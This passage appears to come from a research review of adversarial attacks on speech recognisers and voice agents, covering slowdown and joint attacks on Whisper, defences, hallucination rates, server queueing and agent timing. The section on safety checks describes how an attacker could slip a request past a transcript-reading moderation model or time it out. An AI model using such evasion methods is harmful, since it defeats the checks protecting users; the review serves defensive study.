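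Whisper retries with more randomness when a transcript is too repetitive, but the perturbation remains in the audio. If the attack targeted only speed, the retry may transcribe the sentence correctly and then stop. After a joint attack, the correct words are still improbable, so the new transcript may be short but still wrong. Gao and colleagues evidently tested without this safeguard, because their printed transcripts repeat a phrase far too often to pass it. Their results therefore don't show how the joint attack would perform against it.

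An attacker who knew the rule could try to pass the check with long text that doesn't repeat itself, or to fail it repeatedly, which would waste more time if it worked. Software could prevent this by checking for repetition during each attempt and limiting the total time for all attempts. Allowing fewer retries would also shorten the delay, but the software would then keep more bad transcripts of ordinary recordings that are hard to transcribe.

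### Filtering the sound

Other defences alter the audio before it reaches the recogniser. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, which matter less for speech recognition. AudioPure cleans the recording with a *diffusion model*, a network that generates sound by removing noise step by step. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compared these methods with adversarial training, which changes the recogniser itself. It gives the following WERs for Whisper-small on English speech.

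| Attack | No defence | Low-pass filter | AudioPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.5% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 16.3% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| *SlothSpeech* | 39.5% | 14.9% | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| *Muting Whisper* | 99.5% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 6.1% |
| Feature-vocoder | 75.4% | 68.4% | 70.9% | 71.3% |

All three defences work well against the older attacks and poorly against the feature-vocoder attack. One reason may be that it alters the speech itself rather than adding noise. The low-pass filter was less effective on Mandarin, where *SlothSpeech* still caused a character error rate of 36%, and the filter raised the error rate on unattacked speech from 6.3% to 10.0%.

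The *SlothSpeech* row doesn't establish that these defences also stop an efficiency attack, because the paper measured neither transcript length nor processing time. If its WER counts every inserted word, the transcripts under adversarial training had at most about 9% too many words, so the attack almost completely failed. But by the same reasoning, the undefended model's transcripts grew by at most about 40%, whereas Gao and colleagues found that *SlothSpeech* made Whisper-small's transcripts five times as long. Either the attack was much weaker here, or the scoring ignored the surplus text and the table can't show whether the defences prevent delay.

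The attacker in these tests also didn't know about the defences, because the researchers computed every attack on an unprotected model. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested a speech denoiser, Demucs, against an attacker that took it into account. The attacker still forced its chosen reply in 53.7% of trials, compared with 91.7% without a defence. A filter that removes most known perturbations may therefore give much less protection once attackers adapt to it.

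*Never Stop Speaking* uses a voice activity detector to place its perturbation only where someone is speaking, so removing silence from the input doesn't help against it. With or without this restriction, 84% of the attack's recordings reached the cap. Removing silence might work better against the muting attack, whose sound comes before the speech, but only if the defence's detector doesn't classify that sound as speech.

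### Adversarial training

Adversarial training creates attacked recordings during training and teaches the recogniser to transcribe them correctly. The standard method computes each perturbation from the gradients of the model being trained. Nafez and colleagues developed a variant, TransferBreaker, for fine-tuned models. It computes half of its perturbations from the public model's gradients, because an attacker can see that model, and the other half from the combined gradients of the public model and the one being trained. An additional loss keeps the encoder's output for an attacked recording close to the public model's output for the clean one.

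The table shows the results for Whisper-medium on Polish. The stand-in is a model that the attacker trains with the same defence but different data.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard adversarial training | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER without attack | 9.6% | 12.9% | 12.0% |
| WER, attack made on the public model | 86.7% | 44.0% | 24.2% |
| WER, attack made on the stand-in | – | – | 44.1% |
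| WER, white-box attack | – | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| Training time per epoch (one pass through the data) | 0.42 h | 2.91 h | 5.20 h |

TransferBreaker is clearly better than standard adversarial training when the attacker has only the public model, but its advantage shrinks when the attacker copies the defence to build a stand-in model. Across six combinations of model and language, average WER under the stand-in attack was 43.1% with TransferBreaker and 45.0% with standard adversarial training. An ensemble attack using six saved versions of the stand-in raised WER by only two or three points in the Polish tests. An attacker with white-box access still pushed WER above 50%.

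TransferBreaker took about 12 times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning, but it does not slow transcription afterwards. It also made more errors on audio without an attack. Its WER on such audio averaged 18.9% over all four models and three languages, compared with 16.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of about 2.5 errors per 100 words.

It is unclear whether such training would keep the decoder from producing overlong transcripts. The training transcripts end normally, so the model should learn to end its transcript despite a perturbation, but the perturbations were designed only to change the words. Gao and colleagues propose adversarial training that focuses on the end token and on repetition. A test of their proposal would need to report transcript length, processing time and WER.

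### Smoothing for full-duplex models

Shamsaie and Modarressi attacked a model that follows the design of Moshi, an open *full-duplex* speech model. Every 80 milliseconds, it turns the user's voice into a list of 512 numbers, then replaces that list with the closest match from a fixed set of codes. The rest of the model works only with these codes.

Their defence, published in September 2026, adds random noise during training. It adds some to the lists just before the model chooses a code, with more noise in the directions where lists with the same code already vary most. It also adds noise to the recording, shaped to stay roughly where speech would hide it from a listener. Training penalises the model for responding differently to the noisy and clean versions. After training, the model runs without added noise, so the defence causes no delay.

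They compared it with other defences against a white-box attacker who knew which defence was in use. The attacker tried to force a chosen reply or keep the model silent.

| Defence | Chosen reply | Silence | Chosen reply, simulated room | WER of the model's own speech, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 46.3% | 7.4% |
| Speech denoiser | 53.7% | 49.2% | 18.9% | 7.9% |
| Random noise added to the input | 28.9% | 26.1% | 15.2% | 9.8% |
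| Adversarial training | 19.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| New smoothing method | 8.3% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 7.7% |

Training with the new method also took only 1.4 times as long as training without it, compared with 3.4 times for adversarial training. It is surprising that training on random noise should protect a model better than training on actual attacks. This may be because the defence made the attacker's gradients less useful without making the model much harder to fool. Choosing a code is a discrete step with no usable gradient, so the attacker had to approximate one there. An attack that doesn't need gradients would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

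A second version of the defence gives a mathematical guarantee by running the model on 1,000 noisy copies and taking the most common decision. It could certify 47% of decisions against small changes to the lists of numbers. By the paper's estimate, these changes correspond to perturbations with about a twentieth of the amplitude that a listener might begin to notice, far weaker than the attacks in the table. This version also needs 1,000 times as much computation for every decision, which makes it a poor defence for a system that has to answer quickly.

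None of these attacks tried to make the model talk for too long. The model's design may limit how much extra computation such an attack could cause, because it processes 12.5 steps per second whether it is talking or silent. A longer reply would take up more of the conversation but would not increase the computation per second. This is an inference from the design, not a measured result.

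## Evidence from deployed recognisers, shared servers and chained models

Speech recognisers sometimes invent sentences or repeat a phrase dozens of times even without an attack. Operators can use these failures to estimate how often ordinary use will produce wrong or overlong transcripts, but the failures are weaker evidence of what an attacker can do. Most evidence on how one slow request affects other users comes from servers and chains of models that process text or images.

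### Invented text and loops without an attacker

In the best-known audit, *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection, through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance by describing violence. In one of Koenecke's examples, a speaker hesitantly describes a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper adds a passage about a "terror knife" and the killing of "a number of people". Inventions were more common for speakers who paused for longer, as many people with aphasia do. The same group returned to these speakers in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) and called for audits driven by the communities concerned.

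The link with pauses is a reason to test recognisers on audio without any speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper-large-v3 301,317 such files, including animal sounds, machinery, artificial noise and silence. The model produced words for 40.3% of them. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of this invented output, probably because Whisper was trained on video subtitles. Loops appeared in 9.1% of the invented transcripts, or 3.7% of all the files.

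Newer measurements give very different rates, even for the same model.

| Source | Recogniser | Audio without speech | Files for which it wrote text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Whisper-large-v3 | 301,317 mixed files | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper-large-v3 | 42 clips of room tone | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper-large-v3 | 1,168 clips of other sounds | 89.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper-large-v3 | Non-speech test set | 86.9% |
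| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper-small | Non-speech test set | 72.6% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR | Selected noise files | 25.2% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | FunASR | Selected noise files | 29.3% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Seed-ASR | Selected noise files | 25.2% |

The later rows come from three 2026 sources: Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues' *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, and *Whisper-Aware LLM*. The last three recognisers are newer than Whisper-large-v3, so the fault is not limited to Whisper. Their lower rates don't prove that they are better, because the test files differ. The rates also depend on how outputs are counted. Whisper-large-v3 wrote something for every one of Zolkepli's room-tone clips, but 38% of those outputs contained only marks such as a full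 stop.

None of these rates is a WER, because WER divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero here. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the correct transcript of such audio is empty, so any text is an error.

Loops also occur when somebody is speaking. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before them, after them or both. With 30-second sounds that didn't overlap the speech, 44.5% of the transcripts contained a loop or a familiar invented phrase. About three-quarters of those failures, or roughly a third of all the transcripts, involved loops. Silence caused failures nearly as often as other sounds did, though fewer of those failures were loops.

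A related test by Barański and colleagues, using audio that nobody had optimised, gives a rough idea of how much surplus text these failures add. Without any defence, 21% of the transcripts failed and the average WER was 105%. When a voice activity detector first removed the non-speech parts, these figures fell to 0.2% and 8%. If the failures account for the whole difference in WER, each failed transcript had on average between four and five errors for every word spoken, and nearly all of them must have been insertions.

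Zolkepli tested repetition using 1,440 clips in which a sound or phrase occurs a known number of times. Whisper-large-v3 rarely wrote too many copies. The faster Whisper-large-v3-turbo wrote at least 18 times too many on the worst 5% of clips, and two versions fine-tuned by a Malaysian group wrote 55 and 73 times too many on the same measure. One of those versions wrote much less than the original on audio without speech, but it also wrote nothing for 58% of the clips with real repetition, so training a recogniser to write nothing when there is no speech can also make it delete speech.

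Both Zolkepli and Barański's team disabled Whisper's retries, which would have caught some of the loops. Their results may still be realistic for many services. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users, has none of the thresholds that trigger those retries in OpenAI's code.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary failure

How often these failures occur in practice depends mostly on the audio. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for two signs of failure: a run of six or more identical tokens, or words where a voice activity detector found no speech. At least one sign appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of unedited YouTube clips, 2.9% from recordings of meetings, 0.4% from conference calls and 0.01% from carefully selected read speech.

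The laboratory evidence is stronger because Gao and colleagues tested the joint attack on read English, where natural loops are far too rare to explain the long transcripts they found.

The same rates can make attacks hard to detect. Suppose one recording in 1,000 carries a joint attack and a monitor using Zolkepli's two signs catches every one. In 1,000 recordings of meetings, it would flag about 29 ordinary failures and one attack, which would make the alarm nearly useless. It would be reliable on clean read speech, where it would flag about ten attacks and one ordinary failure in 10,000 recordings.

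Natural failures show that a decoder can run on without anyone suppressing its end token, so an operator has reason to limit loops whether or not attackers exist. They don't show how easily an attacker could cause such a failure on purpose, because they arise mainly where speech is absent or weak, while the joint attack adds a faint signal to clear speech. They also don't show whether the attack would still work when played through a loudspeaker or would transfer to a model with secret weights.

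None of the experiments on efficiency or joint attacks described so far targeted a deployed speech service. The closest is the accuracy attack that Jin and colleagues tried on two commercial recognisers. These experiments do not show whether anyone has used a joint attack against a live service. An operator could easily mistake such an attack for an ordinary failure, since both can produce a wrong transcript that ends in a loop.

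### One slow request in a queue

When several people share a recogniser, a slow request can delay people whose own audio is unaltered. The following example is illustrative arithmetic, not a measurement of any service. One machine transcribes recordings one at a time, in order of arrival. A normal request takes 0.4 seconds and an attacked one takes 4 seconds, as in the earlier timing estimate based on white-box attacks. Requests arrive at random, at an average rate of 1.75 per second. A standard result from queueing theory gives the mean wait before processing begins:

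mean wait = λ · E[S²] / ( 2 · (1 − λ · E[S]) )

Here λ is the arrival rate, S is the processing time of a request, and E means the average. Without an attack, E[S] is 0.4 and E[S²] is 0.16, so the mean wait is 1.75 × 0.16 / (2 × 0.3), or 0.47 seconds.

| Share of requests attacked | Share of time the machine is busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.47 s |
| 1% | 76% | 1.2 s |
| 2% | 83% | 2.4 s |
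| 3% | 89% | 5.0 s |
| 4% | 95% | 14 s |
| 5% | Work arrives faster than it can finish | Grows without limit |

With 2% of requests attacked, the machine's total work rises by only 18%, but the mean wait is five times as long. While the machine spends 4 seconds on one recording, seven more arrive on average, and it has less spare time to clear the backlog. With 5% attacked, the average request takes 0.58 seconds, but a new one arrives every 0.57 seconds, so the queue never clears.

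Spare capacity helps a lot. If half as many requests arrive, attacking 2% of them raises the mean wait from 0.11 to 0.36 seconds, and the queue stays stable until about a fifth of requests are attacks. A tighter length cap helps even more. If the cap limits each attacked request to 0.6 seconds, the mean wait at the original arrival rate is 0.49 seconds with 2% attacked and 0.53 seconds with 5%, so other users would hardly notice the delay.

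### Servers that handle many requests together

Large services usually process many requests at once through *batching*, in which a graphics processor can generate the next token for all of them in a single pass. In the simplest version, a group of requests starts together and the next group waits until the longest has finished, so one looping transcript delays everyone. *Continuous batching* avoids this by giving each finished request's place to a new one immediately, so a long request occupies only one place.

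Continuous batching shortens the wait in the queue example because one slow request no longer blocks the rest. Suppose that requests don't slow each other down, and that the machine has 16 places and receives 28 requests per second, which keeps each place as busy as the single machine was. With 2% of requests attacked, a standard approximation gives a mean wait of about 0.07 seconds instead of 2.4. Attacking 5% still overwhelms the machine, because the total work exceeds its capacity.

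In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks which only lengthen a model's output do little harm to other users of modern text servers. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on vLLM with up to 16 requests in a batch. Even when 50 to 75% of the requests came from LoopLLM, the attack on text models mentioned earlier, other users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token and about 7% longer for each token after that.

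They also derive a limit on the extra wait. If the server has enough memory and spare capacity, an attacking request delays another user by at most the time needed to read the attacker's input, divided by the number of places. For an input that takes 100 milliseconds to read on a server with 16 places, the limit is about 6 milliseconds, however long the attacker's output becomes. But longer outputs keep places busy for longer, so enough of them will eventually use up the spare capacity, and the limit will no longer hold.

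Their own later tests applied more pressure. The table gives ordinary users' mean wait for the first token when the attacks only lengthened the output.

| Text model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.12 s | 1.80 s | 0.85 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 0.13 s | 3.46 s | 10.55 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 0.10 s | 1.07 s | 13.29 s |

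LoopLLM had barely affected Qwen3-8B in the first test, but here it made other users wait 12 times as long, probably because the server ran out of memory. A server stores a set of numbers for every token of every running request, so that later tokens can attend to earlier ones. When this store fills up, the server has to interrupt some requests and redo part of their work later. That happened 1,104 times under LoopLLM on Qwen3-8B and never under Engorgio, which didn't lengthen the wait for the first token but made each later token about 38% slower. The claim that longer outputs barely delay the start of other users' answers therefore holds only while memory is plentiful. Wang and colleagues' own attack, which targets the server's scheduler, generally caused longer waits at lower cost to the attacker.

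In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a small reasoning model on their own vLLM server and made 10% of the requests attacks. Other requests waited 40 milliseconds for their first token instead of 22, and output speed fell from about 80 to below 60 tokens per second. The relative increase in the wait is much larger than in the first test, by Wang and colleagues, but the extra 18 milliseconds are too short for a person to notice. The attack also changed the server's load much more than in that test, because the server was nearly idle beforehand. The number of requests running at a time rose from about two to 17.4, and a cap on output length cut it to 6.2.

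Neither group tested speech. Zolkepli's remarks on vLLM imply that people serve Whisper with the same software, so continuous batching would probably give other users similar protection. Whisper's memory use should also help protect them. At two bytes per number, Whisper-large stores about 0.16 megabytes for each position it attends to. The 1,500 audio positions take up 246 megabytes before the decoder produces any text. A 22-token transcript adds 4 megabytes and a 301-token transcript adds 49, so an attacked request needs only about 18% more memory than a normal one. Memory use can grow much more in text models. Miao and colleagues' attack lengthened one model's answers from an average of 424 tokens to 13,346.

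But the attacked transcript occupies that memory about ten times as long, so more requests are in memory at once. A speech service with little spare capacity could still slow down for everyone. This calculation covers only recognisers like Whisper with a low length cap, and a model that gives long spoken answers could use much more memory. However a server protects its other users, the person whose recording carries the perturbation still waits for the whole transcript. That delay matters most when software acts on the transcript.

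### When one model's output is another's workload

A recogniser is often one step in a chain, followed by a translator or a language model, so excess output from one model becomes extra work for the next. The most detailed tests of this effect use images. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied chains in which a detector finds objects in a picture and sends each one to a more specialised model. In a traffic-monitoring chain, for example, cars go to a licence-plate reader and people to a face recogniser. The attack makes the detector report many nonexistent objects of the type handled by the model that needs the most computation.

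The researchers tested five basic chains with white-box access and increased the number of operations by factors of 329 to 2,408. (The text gives 622 as the minimum, but the table lists 329 for traffic monitoring, apparently because the table shows the result of attacking the branch that needs less computation.) These chains used untrained weights, so their detections were meaningless even without an attack. The tests can therefore show how extra detections multiply work, but not how often a working detector would produce them. When the researchers made the perturbations on a different detector, the number of operations rose by factors of only about 4 to 58.

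Operation counts again predicted delay poorly. A smart-home chain performed 870 times as many operations but took only about twice as long, 11.7 seconds instead of 5.7, because most of its time went to a final language model, which received a summary of limited size however many objects the detector reported. In the traffic chain, sending false cars to the plate reader multiplied the operations by 983 and the time by 87. Sending false people to the face recogniser multiplied the operations by 336 and the time by 305, because that branch handled many small jobs largely one after another.

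A sixth chain, also for traffic monitoring, used trained models and gives a better idea of a working system.

| Set-up | Inputs per second | Plate-reader requests processed | Requests dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attack, stricter detection threshold and batching | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, batching and limited queues | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 (96.7%) |
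| Attack, all three defences | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 (96.4%) |

The stricter threshold and batching together recovered very little speed. Limited queues, which discard new requests when full, restored more than half the speed but lost 96.7% of detection requests. An operator under constant attack therefore had to choose between losing those requests and running a system that had almost stopped.

That loss is less severe than it sounds, because most of the discarded requests came from false detections created by the attack. Without an attack, the same test produced only six plate-reader requests. Li, Ji and colleagues conclude that such a system would miss 96% of passing vehicles, but that holds only if the queue discards real and false detections at the same rate. The running times and speeds also imply that each test used only about ten images.

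A larger test, with 100 images, is closer to the queue example. When one image carried the attack, throughput fell from 0.66 to 0.32 images per second. Processing the whole set took 314 seconds instead of 151, so the attacked image added more time than the other 99 needed together. The average time an image took to pass through the chain rose from 37 to 65 seconds. With so few attacks, the stricter threshold and batching raised throughput to 0.69 without discarding requests. The severe trade-off between speed and coverage therefore applies to sustained attacks, and occasional ones may be manageable.

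None of the six chains processes speech, and a speech recogniser would probably multiply the work of later models by much less. The detector sent the plate reader more than 900 requests per attacked image, and each required a separate run of a large model. Whisper can write at most 448 tokens per attempt, and a language model can read them all in one pass. The effect could be larger if later software split a transcript into many separate jobs, such as a database search for every sentence. A transcript that repeated "It's a great place" dozens of times would then trigger dozens of searches, unless the software removed duplicates first.

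## Why delay and partial transcripts matter in voice agents

A voice agent acts on speech, for instance by moving money or changing a booking. People who read captions can notice a wrong or late transcript and ignore it, but an agent may act before anyone sees the text. The harm from a joint attack therefore depends partly on when the agent acts. Researchers have measured in some detail how agents handle ordinary speech. Claims about how a joint attack would affect an agent are mostly inferences from those measurements and from white-box attacks on recognisers alone.

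### From speech to action

Suppose a user says "cancel the transfer" to an agent built from separate models. A voice activity detector picks up the start of speech, and a streaming recogniser writes *partial transcripts* while the user is still talking. When the user falls silent, the agent decides whether they have finished, a step called *endpointing*. If so, it passes the final transcript to a language model, which writes a *tool call*, a structured request for other software to carry out. That software cancels the transfer and returns a result. The language model then writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud.

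*Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) times the parts of an agent that plays a hospital receptionist. *Voice-Light* (Braun, 2026) times another agent over 36 replies to one person and gives a full breakdown for 13 of them. The table gives medians except for the silence setting and the web searches.

| Step | Qiu and colleagues | Braun |
|---|---|---|
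| Waiting for silence | 700 ms (fixed setting) | 502 ms |
| Final transcript | 337–509 ms | Not timed separately |
| First output from the language model | 296–457 ms | 336 ms |
| Tool call | Not timed | 234–408 ms for several web searches, about 2 s for slower ones |
| First synthesised sound | 219–316 ms | 444 ms |
| Delivery to the browser | Not timed | 95 ms |

These steps overlap, so the times in a column don't add up to the total wait. In Braun's agent, the median wait between the end of speech and the first sound sent back was 758 milliseconds. Qiu and colleagues report 755 milliseconds, but that covers only the language model, the wait for a complete sentence and the synthesiser. Adding the 700 milliseconds of silence brings the total to about 1.5 seconds, or 1.8 if the transcript isn't ready when the silence ends.

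Commercial agents respond at similar speeds. *TASTE2* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Voice took 1.1 seconds to start replying to short inputs and 2.2 seconds after a minute of speech. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) sets a target response time of about one second for conversations with patients, with half of that for the language model. Some newer models work directly from sound, without a transcript. In *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), one such model usually produced its first token within 40 milliseconds, compared with 800 milliseconds for Whisper-large-v3 followed by a language model.

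*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, counts a reply as late after 2.75 seconds, or after 4 seconds if the agent had to call a tool. A 300-token loop adds about 3.7 seconds to recognition by the earlier timing estimate, which would make almost any reply late. That estimate comes from white-box attacks on Whisper and may not apply to Braun's recogniser, which is a transducer.

### Deciding that someone has finished

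People pause in the middle of sentences, so an agent that replies after a short silence will sometimes cut them off. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) measures the trade-off between interruptions and delay in Turkish. An agent has to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn to keep interruptions to at most 10% of mid-turn pauses. A model that also used the words to judge whether the turn was over reduced the wait by only about 0.1 seconds. Such a model would help little with "cancel the transfer", which sounds complete whether or not a condition follows.

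Commercial agents balance speed and accuracy differently. In *TurnBench* (2026), one system detected 84.5% of turn endings with a median delay of 368 milliseconds and a false-alarm rate of 5.5%. A Gemini model had false-alarm rates of 1 to 3%, but it missed about a third of the endings and took 1,234 milliseconds. People do much better because they anticipate the ending. They typically started speaking roughly 150 milliseconds before the other person finished.

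### How partial transcripts change

A streaming recogniser may revise its early words as it receives more audio. The software in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) shows provisional text during speech, then transcribes the complete utterance again after the endpoint. Whisper was built for complete recordings, so streaming versions need workarounds. *WhisperPipe* (2026) describes software that compares each new transcript with the previous one, starting at the first word. It commits the part that stays nearly the same and cuts the corresponding audio from the buffer. This saves work, but later context can no longer correct the committed words.

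Some recognisers never revise words they have already output. *Confucius4-R2T2* (2026) defines a "stable-prefix" recogniser as one in which each transcript begins with the whole of the previous one. The transcript can still be wrong or incomplete. For example, "Cancel the transfer" can be a stable and accurate transcript of the first second of a longer sentence.

The simplest policy is to ignore partial transcripts when choosing an action. Qiu and colleagues display them to the user but send only final text to the language model. Other agents start work earlier to save time. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone assistant that looks for likely web searches in the partial transcript. It checks after six words, after every five further words, and at pauses longer than 300 milliseconds. If it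 finds one, it starts the search while the user is still speaking and gives the result to the language model. This reduced the median wait for a reply from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds.

Braun's agent prepares a reply after as little as 80 to 160 milliseconds of apparent silence, but withholds it until the final transcript arrives. The agent discards the prepared reply if a word changes, but not if only the punctuation does. In the 13 fully traced turns, replies took 667 milliseconds when the agent could use prepared work and 1,513 when it couldn't. Braun cautions that the second group may simply have contained harder turns.

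### One opening, two requests

The following timeline is hypothetical. A user says either "cancel the transfer" or "cancel the transfer only if it hasn't cleared". The bank's cancellation tool stops a pending transfer free of charge. If the money has already gone, the tool sends the other bank a request to return it, for a fee.

The first three words take one second. In the longer request, the user then pauses for 0.5 seconds and finishes at 2.8 seconds. The agent waits for 0.7 seconds of silence, then takes another 0.7 seconds to finish the transcript and start the tool call. It acts on the short request at 2.4 seconds and on the long one at 4.2 seconds. An agent that acted at the first 300-millisecond pause would send the cancellation at 1.3 seconds in both cases.

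Acting early saves 1.1 seconds on the short request and does no harm. In the long request, shown in the table, a pending transfer clears at 6.0 seconds, the attack delays the transcript by 3.7 seconds, and the agent's time limit expires two seconds after the endpoint.

| What the agent does | Time | If the transfer is still pending | If the transfer has already cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at the pause | 1.3 s | Cancels it, as asked | Tries to recall it, against the request |
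| Waits for the full sentence | 4.2 s | Cancels it, as asked | Leaves it alone, as asked |
| Waits for the delayed transcript | 7.9 s | Misses the chance to cancel | Leaves it alone |
| Times out and uses the words from before the pause | 5.5 s | Cancels it | Tries to recall it, against the request |
| Times out and does nothing | 5.5 s | Lets it clear | Leaves it alone |
| Times out and requests a temporary hold | 5.5 s | Holds it and asks the user | Finds nothing to hold |

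The two requests have the same correct transcript at 1.3 seconds, so a more accurate recogniser would not prevent the mistake. Limiting the cancellation tool to pending transfers and requiring a separate tool call for recalls would prevent it, because the agent could then act at the pause without causing harm for either request.

The delayed row applies only if the attack slows transcription but leaves the words nearly intact, as the doubling loss did on a small Whisper model. A joint attack would probably leave no usable instruction, so the agent couldn't recover the request by waiting longer.

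### How a delay or a missing phrase could cause harm

A stop command quickly loses its value when it is delayed. In *Joi-Bench-Task*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted five commercial agents while the agents were reporting results. The agents took an average of 1.07 to 2.53 seconds to fall silent after the interruption began. If an agent sent one message per second and could be stopped only through a transcript, an extra 3.7 seconds of delay would let three or four more messages go out.

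The design of Braun's agent suggests that a late transcript could make it miss a stop command. When the user speaks over a reply, the agent lowers its volume and pauses within 500 milliseconds, before it has any text. It then has to tell an interruption from an "mm-hmm". Explicit words such as "stop" quickly identify an interruption, but if the final transcript is slow, the agent waits only another 120 milliseconds. Without better evidence, it treats a short sound as an acknowledgement and resumes talking. A one-word "stop" with a delayed transcript could therefore have no effect unless a separate sound-based detector identified it as an interruption. Braun didn't test this case.

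Losing part of a sentence can be worse than losing all of it, because the rest may still be a valid command. English speakers often put conditions at the end, where an early endpoint or a time limit would remove them. A negation at the beginning can also be lost. If the recogniser misses the first word of "don't cancel the transfer", the agent receives the opposite instruction. Attacks that shorten transcripts could cause such losses, though removing a particular phrase would take more control than the untargeted attacks provide. Under the joint attack on Whisper-large, about half the words at the start of the transcript were wrong. An agent receiving such text would more often ask again or do nothing than carry out the opposite request, but this too is an inference.

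Looping text also reaches the language model. At the average length the joint attack produced on Whisper-large, each attacked request would add about 280 extra tokens to the conversation. This count is approximate because language models split text slightly differently than Whisper does. Over 20 attacked turns, a model that rereads the whole conversation every turn would process nearly 59,000 extra tokens, although many systems store and reuse most of that work. The loops could also displace earlier instructions. Filling a 32,000-token memory would take more than 100 attacked requests, but an agent that keeps only the last 4,000 tokens would lose room for earlier text after a handful.

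Acting on partial transcripts could multiply this burden. Under Jung and colleagues' rule, a partial transcript of 226 words would trigger 45 checks for possible searches. Those checks could lead to 45 searches unless the software recognised the repeated phrase as one request.

### Safety checks that read the transcript

Some agents could use a second model to read each transcript and block dangerous or forbidden requests. In a chain of separate models, this check and the agent's language model read the same text. If an attack turns a harmful request into nonsense, the check may pass it, but the agent gets the same nonsense and has nothing harmful to carry out.

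A model that works directly from sound is more exposed. Shamsaie and Modarressi point out that it produces no transcript to inspect. If an operator adds a recogniser to supply text for the check, an attacker could make that recogniser output harmless-looking text while the main model still interprets the actual request correctly. The check would then approve the text, and the agent would act on the request. Gao and colleagues describe a related use of their joint attack, to keep recognisers from turning harmful or private speech into readable text. They mention hate-speech moderation as one setting but don't test a moderation system.

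Delay creates a separate problem. Suppose the check has one second to reply and the transcript takes four. If the agent proceeds without an answer, an attacker can bypass the check by slowing it down. If the agent blocks the action instead, the attacker can deny service, and some ordinary users will be blocked too. With this second policy, if loops and invented text were as common as in the meeting recordings discussed earlier, and each one caused a timeout, the agent would refuse about 3% of ordinary requests. That may be acceptable for payments but would annoy people asking for weather forecasts.

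### What the agent benchmarks measured

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of task success. A simulated customer calls an agent with one of 278 retail, airline or telephone-service tasks. The agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the correct state and tells the customer what they need to know. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Three commercial voice agents completed 31 to 51% with clear speech, and 26 to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions.

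Misheard speech explains only part of this gap. GPT-4.1, a text model that answers without a long reasoning stage, completed 54% of tasks, only slightly more than the best voice agent did with clear speech. Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failures and attributed 29 to the agent's reasoning mistakes and 26 to transcription errors. Many calls broke down at the identity check because the agent misheard names and email addresses, even when the customer spelled them out, and one small error there could block every later step.

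Average success on the retail tasks was 55% without these difficulties, 51% with noise, 47% with interruptions and similar behaviour, 44% with varied accents, and 38% with everything combined. Differences of a few points may be due to chance, since one agent did slightly better with interruptions than without them. The absolute scores are also out of date. He and colleagues cite a later result from the benchmark's public leaderboard, where GPT-Live-1 scored 84.7% on English tasks.

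*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on 100 recorded requests from 12 people, with hesitations and changes of mind. An agent passed if it called exactly the right tools with the right details. The table includes the share of cases in which an agent called a tool before the user had finished speaking.

| Agent | Called a tool early | Passed, all requests | Passed, self-corrections | Mean time to the answer |
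|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 10.8% | 60% | 59% | 6.89 s |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 17.9% | 49% | 47% | 7.26 s |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 16.9% | 54% | 35% | 4.25 s |
| Grok | 41.6% | 43% | 29% | 6.65 s |
| Ultravox | 23.2% | 41% | 35% | 8.40 s |
| Whisper, GPT-4o and a synthesiser | Not given | 45% | 18% | 10.12 s |

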